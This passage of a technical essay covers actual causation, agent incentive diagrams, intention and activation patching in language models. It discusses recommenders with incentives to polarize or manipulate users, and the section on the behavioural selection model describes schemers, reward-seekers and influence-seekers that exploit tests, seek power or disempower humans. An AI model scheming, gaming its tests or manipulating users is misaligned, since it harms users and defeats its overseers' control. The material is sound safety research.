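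At 80 kilograms, company B is not even part of a cause, although it supplied more than a third of the pollutant. A language model's choice of token has a similar threshold, because the chosen token's logit has to exceed the others. An attention head that supplied a large share of that logit may therefore not be an actual cause of the choice. A researcher who wants to study such contributions should treat the logit as the outcome instead of the token.

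Redundancy also increases the number of causes. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, eight of her voters would have to switch to defeat her. Each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight among her 17 voters is therefore an actual cause, but no single voter is. Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the possible cause. In the election, seven other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each of the 17 voters has a responsibility of 1/8. In the OR circuit, A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2.

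### The choice of variables

The verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match both start, which has the same equations as the OR circuit. Suppose that three neurons between the inputs and y carry out the computation:

N1 = A AND (NOT B)

N2 = B AND (NOT A)

N3 = A AND B

y = N1 OR N2 OR N3

This gives the same y as before for every combination of A and B. With both on, only N3 is active. If we hold N2 at its actual value of 0 and switch A off, N3 turns off, N1 stays off and y becomes 0. A is therefore an actual cause by itself in the more detailed model, and so is B.

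Halpern regards the definition's dependence on the choice of variables as an advantage, because including more detailed variables shows that we care about how the outcome came about. That seems fair for a forest fire. In interpretability, however, two researchers can apply the definition correctly to the same run and disagree because one treats a layer as a single block and the other examines its neurons. A claim that a component is an actual cause should therefore include the list of variables used.

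A harder problem arises when two stories have the same equations but people judge them differently. In a variant of the poisoning story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. With A for the antidote and P for the poison:

P = A

Survival = A OR (NOT P)

The man drinks the coffee and survives. Holding the poison in place while removing the antidote would kill him, so the antidote is an actual cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition. Most people would deny this, because the antidote only neutralized a danger it had created. But if B stands for the absence of poison, the equations become B = NOT A and survival = A OR B, the same as in the backup circuit. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two cases alike.

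To solve this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores a witness (the situation that demonstrates dependence) if it is less normal than what happened. The situation where the assassin adds poison without an antidote contradicts the story, so it does not count. This works for stories about people because we have expectations about how people behave, but it is less clear how to rank situations in a network. A researcher might rank combinations of activations by how often they occur on real text, but in the backup circuit, A and B are never both off unless someone intervenes. A strict rule against unusual combinations would therefore also rule out A as a cause.

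### Causation as influence

Lewis responded to preemption differently, by looking more closely at the effect. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. If that counted as a different shattering, the actual one would depend on her throw, but Lewis objected that people don't normally treat a tiny delay as making an event a different one. L. A. Paul had suggested keeping the event the same and asking whether it would have happened later, or not at all, without the cause. *Causation as Influence* extends this idea to all the details of both the cause and the effect.

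In this theory, an alteration of an event is either a fully specific version of that event or a similar alternative to it. An event C influences a distinct event E if there is a substantial range of alterations of C, not too distant from what happened, each matched to an alteration of E that would have occurred if that alteration of C had. At least some of these alterations of E must differ from one another. Whether, when and how E occurs therefore depends on whether, when and how C occurs. C causes E if a chain of influence runs from C to E.

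This solves the late preemption case. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

It also deals with trumping, a kind of preemption that Jonathan Schaffer discovered. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. The soldiers would still have advanced if only one officer had shouted, and the sergeant's order can reach them without interruption. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

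A network could contain the same arrangement. Suppose two heads both write "Paris", and a later component copies the first head's word if there is one and the second head's word otherwise. Zeroing either head leaves the output at "Paris", so ablation does not distinguish them. Replacing the first head's word with "Rome" changes the output to "Rome", but replacing the second head's word has no effect. Halpern's definition gives the same result, provided that each head's variable has a value for each word, because AC2 allows any alternative value of X. An experiment that switches a component off therefore tests only one way of altering it.

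One objection is that almost everything influences everything else a little. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis replied that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. When Suzy's throw makes only a small difference, he relied on that difference being larger than the one Billy's throw makes. Influence is therefore a matter of rough degree, which depends on how many alterations of the cause we consider, how far they depart from the actual event, and how much the effects differ. This is a practical problem for neural networks, where most components change most logits by some tiny amount, so researchers have to choose a cutoff that the theory doesn't supply.

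Another objection uses a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. If she saw that he was going to do something else, she would take control and make him comply. He does what she wants on his own, so she does nothing. Jones's initial brain state surely caused his behaviour, but any alteration of it would have led to the same behaviour, so it had no influence on what he did.

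Lewis replied by finding an intermediate step, the combination of Jones's later brain state and the neuroscientist's decision. Jones's initial brain state influences this combination. The combination influences his behaviour, because once the neuroscientist has decided not to act, a change in Jones's brain would change what he does. These two influences form a chain, even though the initial brain state does not influence the behaviour. The behaviour would change only if Jones were about to do something else and the neuroscientist had already decided to leave him alone, and altering the initial state never produces that combination.

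The reply works only if there is such a step. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, compares two cases of this type, one from Hall and one from Schaffer, and argues that Hall's is the better counterexample because it has no stepwise influence for Lewis to appeal to. If the model has a variable for whether the neuroscientist acts, Halpern's definition can handle Frankfurt's original case without a chain, by holding her inaction fixed while changing Jones's initial brain state.

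Chains also bring back the problem of transitivity. Lewis discusses a general form of the hiker case, in which Black makes a move against Red, Red responds with an effective countermove, and Red wins. He accepts that Black's move caused Red's victory, and he explains away our reluctance to say so by noting that the move may also have prevented an earlier victory for Red, that moves like it usually help Black, and that Red would have won without it. The last point applies to every case of preemption, so Lewis thinks it should not trouble anyone who accepts preempting causes.

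He adds that historians trace chains in this way without further checks because nobody can know much about what would have happened over long periods. That is a good reason for historians, but it doesn't apply to a network, where a researcher can remove the first event and rerun the computation. Tracing a chain shows how an output came about on one run. The chain alone is a poor guide to changing the output, since removing the boulder would not improve the hiker's chances.

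### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Actual causation concerns one run at a time. To describe a whole set of runs, Pearl defined probabilities that a cause is necessary or sufficient. For a cause A and an outcome y that are each on or off, with y(a) again meaning the value y would have under do(A = a):

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y(0) = 0 given A = 1 and y = 1). Among runs where both occurred, this is how often the outcome would have been absent without the cause.
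- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y(1) = 1 given A = 0 and y = 0). Among runs where neither occurred, this is how often adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(y(1) = 1 and y(0) = 0). Among all runs, this is how often the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

PN and PS use different runs, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the table below, B is on for 90% of prompts in the AND and OR circuits, whether or not A is on. In the backup circuit, B turns on for 90% of the prompts on which A is off, and whether B would turn on if A were off is fixed for each prompt.

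| Circuit | PN | PS | PNS | Share of runs with A = 1 and y = 1 where A alone is an actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = A AND B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| y = A OR B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Backup | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The OR and backup circuits have the same probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency, because both probabilities are calculated with B responding as it normally would. Only actual causation distinguishes a network where A and B work at the same time from one where B waits until A fails. But PN is the number to use when deciding whether to remove A, because it correctly measures how often removal would stop the output. In both circuits, that is only 10% of the runs where A was active.

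In studies of people, researchers can often give only a range for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but in a network they can run each prompt with and without the cause and count the outcomes. Researchers have also applied necessity and sufficiency to individual steps in a model's written reasoning.

### Computing actual causes for network predictions

AC2 requires a search over sets of variables to hold fixed, and the computation needed grows quickly with the number of variables. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete under his modified definition, so a proposed witness is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When the candidate is a set of variables, the problem also includes checking AC3, which puts it in a somewhat harder class called D1P. Deciding whether a candidate is an actual cause is harder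 still under the 2005 definition.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes every actual cause of a network's prediction exactly. The variables are the network's true-or-false input features, and a causal model states how some of them depend on others. In the running example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure.

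Removing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so they are a but-for cause. Removing only the negative cashflow leaves the score above the 0.5 threshold because, under the equations for this applicant, that change leads to unsecured exposure. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow brings the score below the threshold. Negative cashflow is therefore an actual cause too, for the same reason as A in the backup circuit.

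A complete search gives each variable one of three roles: changed as a candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With n variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations. Strobel and colleagues check these combinations in groups. Their algorithm leaves some roles undecided and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for all the combinations that remain. If the bounds show that the prediction can't change, the algorithm discards the group. If they show that the prediction must change, it has found a cause. Otherwise it decides one more role and repeats the calculation. Strobel and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all minimal causes.

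They tested it on randomly generated causal models, with nine runs at each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run on a single GPU. The networks in the main test had 480 hidden units:

| Number of input variables | New algorithm | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | median 5.8 s | median 92.0 s |
| 22 | median 6.7 s | every run timed out |
| 28 | median 34.5 s | every run timed out |
| 30 | a third of runs timed out | every run timed out |
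| 34 | every run timed out | every run timed out |

A heuristic search was faster than the new algorithm with up to ten variables, but it timed out on every run with 16 or more. Network size hardly affected the new algorithm's running time, which was about four seconds at ten variables with either 96 or 8,160 hidden units.

Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 29.6% had at least 15. Another 18.3% had none, meaning that no allowed change moved the output by more than 0.3. Only 0.5% of the causes consisted of a single variable, and about 40% contained more than eight, which would make them hard to use as explanations.

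They also studied the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. They trained a network to flag households whose benefit decisions might contain errors, and wrote a causal model with 20 variables from the federal regulations. Across 11 flagged household profiles, the algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for exhaustive search, and found a median of 23 causes. When they treated the 20 features as independent, the median rose to 50 causes. Of the causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning the prediction did not change once the dependent features had responded.

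The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The causes therefore explain why the network flagged a household, but are weak evidence about why a caseworker made an error. Some causes also can't be acted on directly, such as "eligible", which the regulations determine from other features. Treating each of the network's 480 hidden units as a binary variable would give up to about 10²²⁹ combinations, so this method can't do an exact search over individual neurons without a much simpler causal model.

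Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give up exact search so that their method can scale. Their example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her. Changing only her credit would not have helped either. But Alice did not actually fail a credit check. If that fact is held fixed, she would have received the loan had she been a man, so her gender is the actual cause. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features, splits the responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit.

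The probabilistic causal impact measure averages over many randomly chosen sets of variables to hold fixed, instead of checking whether at least one set reveals a dependence. It combines necessity and sufficiency into a score rather than a yes or no. Under stated conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In a synthetic test that included overdetermination and preemption, the measure agreed with actual causality on all ten checks. It also worked on problems too large for exhaustive search to finish in 60 minutes. Holding variables fixed was essential, because without it the measure ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

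The method requires a fitted causal model from which a researcher can sample counterfactual outcomes, and the score depends on which sets the researcher makes likely to be sampled. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, and that finding it takes as much computation as checking every set in the worst case. A low score from a limited number of samples is therefore weaker evidence against a cause than a completed exact search that finds no dependence.

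## What an AI agent controls, responds to and intends

The relations described so far hold between events and their effects. Incentives also depend on an objective, because they concern which effects would help a system score well. A recommender can therefore change its users' opinions without having an incentive to do so.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximize the sum of the utility nodes, and chance nodes represent all other variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give every node except the decision an equation. Once the agent supplies the missing equation, called its policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model that allows interventions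 and counterfactuals.

One of their examples is a content recommender that could get more clicks by polarizing its users. Here is a simplified version with numbers:

- O is the user's original opinion, left or right with equal probability.
- M is the system's guess at O, which is right 80% of the time.
- D is the decision about which posts to show. They can lean left or right, and their tone can be calm or angry.
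- P = 1 if the user's opinions become more extreme, which happens when the posts are angry.
- Q = 1 if the user quarrels with a relative, which happens when P = 1.
- U is the number of clicks, the system's utility:

U = 10 × (posts match O) + (posts are calm) + 3P

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The recommender observes M but not O. Its best policy is to follow the guess and show angry posts, which gets 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11 clicks on average. Following the guess with calm posts instead would get 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9.

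### Value of information and response incentives

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. If V* is the highest average utility any policy can reach, the condition is:

V*(X observed) > V*(X not observed)

Without M, the recommender would have to pick a side at random, and its average would fall from 11 clicks to 8. If it could observe O directly, its average would rise to 13. So M adds an average of 3 clicks, and observing O would add another 2.

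The graphical test adds an arrow from X to the decision, if there isn't one already. X passes if it could then carry information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Information can pass along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent observes the variable in the middle. It can't pass between two causes of a common effect unless the agent observes that effect or something further downstream. M passes because M and U share the unobserved cause O. The test doesn't apply to P or Q, because an agent can't observe the results of a decision before making it.

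A response incentive concerns which variables affect the decision. Write D(x) for the decision under do(X = x). X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, there is some intervention and some set of background conditions for which:

D(x) ≠ D

The intervention comes after the agent has settled on its policy, so the agent can't revise the policy in response. Changing the user's original opinion (O) changes the guess (M), which changes the posts, so O and M both have response incentives. To test whether a variable X has a response incentive on a graph, we first delete the arrows into the decision from observations with no value of information. We then look for a directed path from X to the decision. Designers often want a response incentive, for instance on a shutdown button.

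A second example from Everitt and colleagues shows that a variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. The example is a model that predicts university grades from an applicant's high school and gender. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, while gender affects neither. Race has no value of information, because adding it would not improve the prediction when the school is already an input. But race does have a response incentive, because a change in race would change the school and therefore the prediction. If the designers remove the school from the inputs, the response incentive disappears and race gains value of information. Checking only for value of information would therefore give the wrong answer in both designs about whether the model has an incentive to respond to race.

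### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing X's equation as well as its own policy. With π for a policy and g for a new equation that uses only X's existing inputs, the condition is:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with X = g]

If the recommender could make its guess perfect, or make every user left-leaning, it would average 13 clicks. If it could make opinions extreme by some other means, it could show calm posts and average 8 + 1 + 3 = 12. It would gain nothing by controlling Q. The graphical test is whether a directed path leads from X to the utility, again after deleting the arrows from useless observations.

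Value of control includes things the agent has no means of changing. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program always has this kind of incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if nothing it does could bring that about. The instrumental control incentive leaves such cases out. It exists when, under every optimal policy and for some observation, there is an alternative decision d for which:

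E[U(D, X(d))] ≠ E[U]

Both averages are conditional on that observation. U(D, X(d)) is the utility if the agent makes its usual decision D but X takes the value it would have had under d. The difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect of the decision through X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by imagining two copies of the decision, one of which affects the world only through X. If that copy affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In the recommender, keeping the angry posts but giving P the value it would have had with calm posts lowers the average utility from 11 to 8, so there is an instrumental control incentive on P. The graphical test for this incentive is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

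| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, original opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| M, system's guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| P, extreme opinions | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Q, family quarrel | Not applicable | No | No | No |

The recommender's best policy causes every quarrel in this example, but it has no incentive to cause them, because quarrels don't affect clicks.

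### What the tests assume

Everitt and colleagues prove that each graphical test is sound and complete. If a graph fails a test, no equations that fit the graph can produce the incentive, and if it passes, at least some can. A pass therefore doesn't establish that the incentive is present, and the graph alone doesn't show how strong it would be.

The definitions describe optimal policies, so they predict a trained system's behaviour only to the extent that training makes it close to optimal. A recommender that never showed angry posts during training might never learn that they work. The tests also require the right causal graph. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and colleagues that inferring incentives requires causal assumptions. Designers know many of the arrows in the graph because they chose the system's objective and inputs.

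The results also cover only a single decision. They can still apply to a long task, because choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. The restriction is a bigger problem when several agents adapt to one another. For example, some reinforcement learning systems (systems that learn by trial and error from rewards) have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the actor's choice through the state of the environment to that score. Under the test, the actor therefore has no incentive to control the environment. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so in practice the actor behaves as if it had that incentive.

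### Intending to change opinions

An instrumental control incentive is close to an intention but isn't the same. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure of getting the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

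Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the outcomes of Y if:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at its values under π]

and no smaller set would satisfy this. Using a set allows for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, when no single reason would be enough. The requirement that the set be as small as possible excludes side effects, such as joining the charity's mailing list.

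The definition also fixes Y only in the circumstances where the agent intended Y's outcome. If a user falls asleep with a video playing, a recommender that maximizes watch time gets its reward but does not intend to get it this way, because its choice of video made no difference. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender does intend this if a sleeping user is the best possible outcome for it.

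We can now compare effects, incentives and intentions in the click example. To remove chance, replace the matching term with its average of 8 and vary how the tone of the posts and the user's opinions affect clicks:

| Clicks | Best posts | Opinions become extreme | Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Intends extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + (calm) + 3P | Angry, 11 against 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
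| 8 + (calm) + 0.5P | Calm, 9 against 8.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 8 + 4 × (angry) − P | Angry, 11 against 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 + 3 × (angry) | Angry, 11 against 8 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 + 3 × (angry OR P) | Angry, 11 against 8 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, the recommender would switch to calm posts if extreme opinions were guaranteed, because it would then get 8 + 1 + 3 = 12 clicks. In the second, angry posts lose more clicks than extreme opinions add, but the incentive remains because opinions would affect clicks if they changed. In the third, extreme opinions reduce clicks by one, so the recommender would get more clicks if its posts had no effect on opinions. This still counts as an instrumental control incentive because the formula only requires a difference in utility. The name is therefore somewhat misleading, and a report of such an incentive should include its sign.

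The last row is a case of overdetermination. Angry posts produce the extra clicks even without extreme opinions, so removing the posts' effect on opinions would not change the number of clicks, and there is no instrumental control incentive. But if extreme opinions were guaranteed, calm posts would do just as well, so the definition counts the extreme opinions as intended. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test. This means that the same graphs allow both, but as the table shows, particular equations can produce either one without the other.

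The choice of variables also matters, as it did for actual causation. Suppose clicks are 8 + 2 × (angry) + P, so that angry posts get 11 clicks and calm posts get 8. Guaranteeing extreme opinions would raise calm posts only to 9, so the recommender does not intend them. Now add a variable for the user's attention, which carries the direct effect of angry posts on clicks. Guaranteeing both the attention and the extreme opinions that angry posts produce would make calm posts just as good, but guaranteeing only one would not. The recommender now intends both outcomes, although its behavior and the clicks it gets have not changed.

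### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Under the definition above, intention depends on what the agent believes. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend that death, because he doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

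Researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when an observer guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition matches the first if the agent finds the best policy after every intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

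They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

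Their tests on the language model GPT-4 are harder to interpret. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

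In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named C-4, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, so it was a faulty intervention by Woodward's standards. The same doubt applies to the ambulance test, because the sentence added there also told GPT-4 that the emergency was real and that help was coming. These tests show that GPT-4 adapts to its prompt, but they are weak evidence about what it intends.

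### Path-specific objectives

One way to remove an incentive is to change the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not improve the recommender's score. However, the predictions must be based on the user's original preferences. A model trained on people who had just read a series of angry posts would include the effect of those posts in its predictions.

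Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea into a general method. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and if deliberate action could easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to rank them. Their method trains the agent to maximize only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. For the recommender, this means calculating clicks as if opinions had developed under some default choice of posts:

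score(d) = U(d, P(default))

In the first row of the table above, with calm posts as the default, angry posts score 8 and calm posts score 9. The recommender now chooses calm posts and gets two fewer real clicks.

Designers can get the default value by simulating what a trusted policy would have done, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing the variable at its current value. The default value must not depend on the agent's own action, or the incentive returns.

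Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into a river. An agent trained with the person's position as the delicate variable takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river anyway, it takes the short one. The method therefore lets the agent respond to changes in the delicate variable. Penalizing changes in the variable instead could give a recommender a reason to stop users from developing new interests by themselves.

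Removing the incentive doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In the third row of the table, angry posts score 12 under the path-specific objective and calm posts score 8, so the recommender still chooses angry posts. Its users still become more extreme.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Farquhar and colleagues assumed that people become more interested in whatever topics they see, and treated these preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove. For example, they worry about a user who would be most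 interested in content that would radicalize them.

The method also has practical limits. Because path-specific effects are hard to identify from data, designers need a simulator or extra assumptions for anything longer than one time step. They also have to draw the causal graph, find a way to measure things like beliefs, and decide which variables are delicate, which is an ethical judgement.

### What a diagram can show about manipulation

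One definition of manipulation is intentional and covert influence. Causal diagrams are useful for assessing intent. If no path runs from a system's decision through a person's beliefs to its utility, the system has no incentive to change those beliefs. If there is such a path, it shows designers where an incentive could arise. The path exists for any AI system whose reward depends on human ratings, because raters see the output before they judge it. For example, a summary that sounds credible but misses the main points may get a high rating. Giving raters an AI assistant that criticizes the output could make them harder to fool, but it wouldn't remove the path.

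The diagrams are much less helpful for the second part. Suppose one recommender changes a user's mind with accurate evidence and another by making the user angry. If both changes lead to the same number of clicks, the two diagrams can have the same arrows and the same equations, even though the posts that provoke anger may bypass the user's deliberation. A more detailed diagram could include deliberation as a variable between the posts and the opinions. Influence that bypassed this variable would then count as covert, and designers could write a path-specific objective that excludes it.

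It is hard to say what that variable would measure. One proposal treats a person as having a boundary, like a cell membrane, and defines manipulation as influence that bypasses it. But evidence and emotional appeals both arrive through the eyes and ears, so the boundary can't be the senses alone. It would have to separate information that a person has evaluated from information that affected them without evaluation, which is the distinction the proposal was meant to explain. Critics also object that almost any message could exploit somebody's biases, so the line between manipulation and other influence depends on social norms. That makes covertness hard to measure, but a recommender can still use covert means without anyone having designed it to. If its objective counts only clicks, it isn't penalized for using covert means to get them.

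### The behavioural selection model

All these incentives follow from an objective that someone has written down. A trained model may have other motives, because training reinforces behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) treats training as a process that selects cognitive patterns, the computations inside an AI that lead it to choose certain actions. A causal graph connects a pattern's actions to reward, then to reinforcement, and then to an outcome called "influence through deployment". Patterns whose actions do more to bring about this outcome are more likely to be in the finished AI.

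Here, a pattern has influence through deployment if it drives the AI's behaviour once developers put the AI to use. This is different from power over the world. A habit of checking arithmetic could have a great deal of influence without giving the AI any power. A pattern that led the AI to take over a company's servers during training might give the AI real power for an hour, but the pattern would have no influence through deployment if the developers then trained it away.

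*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three kinds of pattern that could do well in this selection. Fitness-seekers pursue influence through deployment for its own sake, or something just before it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers want influence through deployment because it would help them achieve another goal. Kludges are collections of narrower habits, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the given tests.

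The graphical test for instrumental control incentives helps to separate the two senses of influence. Treat each pattern as an agent whose utility is whatever it seeks:

| Pattern | What it seeks | Incentive to keep driving the AI's behaviour | Incentive to gain power over the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward in the current training episode | No | Only if power would increase that reward |
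| Influence-seeker | To keep driving the AI's behaviour | Yes, as its goal | Only if power would help it stay in place |
| Schemer | A long-term goal outside training | Yes, as a means | Yes, as a means |

In the graph, influence through deployment comes after the reward, so a reward-seeker has no incentive to keep influencing the AI's behaviour. The answers in the last column are less reassuring than they look. Redwood Research argues that influence-seekers might try to disempower humans once they are capable enough, even though power is not their goal.

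These distinctions matter even if all the patterns behave alike in training, because they may behave very differently afterwards. An AI that exploits flaws in its tests out of narrow habit probably won't invent a new strategy for seizing power, but one that exploits them because it seeks reward might, if power became the easiest way to get reward. Training can't separate patterns that act identically. If a reward-seeker starts out twice as strong as a schemer and every update doubles both, it will still be twice as strong at the end. The outcome then depends on other things, such as which pattern is simpler. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity may count against schemers, since they need an extra step of reasoning that is never useful in training.

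Developers could try to tell the patterns apart with an "honest test", truthfully offering an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker should behave well, because misbehaving might stop the developers from deploying it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. Training the AI to refuse the offer might replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect. These arguments concern idealized cases, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed. Whether the motives an AI reports cause its behaviour is a separate experimental question.

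It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment, where there may be no reward. Redwood Research accepts this ambiguity, but notes that developers may continue training during deployment and that the AI may act as if training continues. Another criticism is that the model leaves out the specific ways motives arise, especially an AI's own reflection on what it wants. Mallen concedes this and thinks reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. He also compares AIs with humans, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. If AIs acquire lasting memories and learn from one another, their motives could keep changing after the selection the model describes has ended.

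## Ablation and patching experiments inside networks

Researchers test which parts of a network produce a behaviour by changing activations during a run and measuring the effect on the output. Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run, and so tests only what differs between the two runs.

### Activation patching on one prompt pair

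Mueller explains the method with subject-verb agreement. The original prompt is "The manager", which a language model should continue with "is". The altered prompt is "The managers", which calls for "are". To test one attention head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the altered prompt and save the head's activation.
2. Run the original prompt and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
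3. Run the original prompt again with the saved activation in place of the head's own, and let all later components respond.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the original prompt, +3 on the altered prompt and −1 in the patched run. The patch raises the logit difference by 2, a third of the 6-point change from altering the whole prompt. This 2-point increase is both the head's total effect on the logit difference and the prompt's indirect effect through the head. The shares of different heads need not add up to 1, since two heads can lie on the same route or interact.

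The sign of a published effect needs checking. Mueller and colleagues' formula subtracts the patched result from the original, which would make this effect −2.

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of mediation analysis in language models, and Mueller cites it as a source for activation patching.

The choice of altered prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. A head that detects job titles would probably have nearly the same activation on "manager" and "managers", so patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model needs the head to process the sentence. Zeroing the head would reveal that contribution, but could give later components unfamiliar input. Replacing activations with their average can cause the same problem. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations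 always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a combination the neurons never produce.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what travels along one route. To test the route from an early head A through a later head B to the logits, a researcher saves A's activation from the altered prompt and then runs the original prompt twice more:

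1. In the first run, B receives A's altered output, while every other component receives A's original output. The researcher saves B's new output.
2. In the second run, only the final logits receive B's new output. Everything else stays as it was on the original prompt.

The change in the logits is the path-specific effect of A through B. If the path goes directly from A to the logits, the change is A's natural direct effect.

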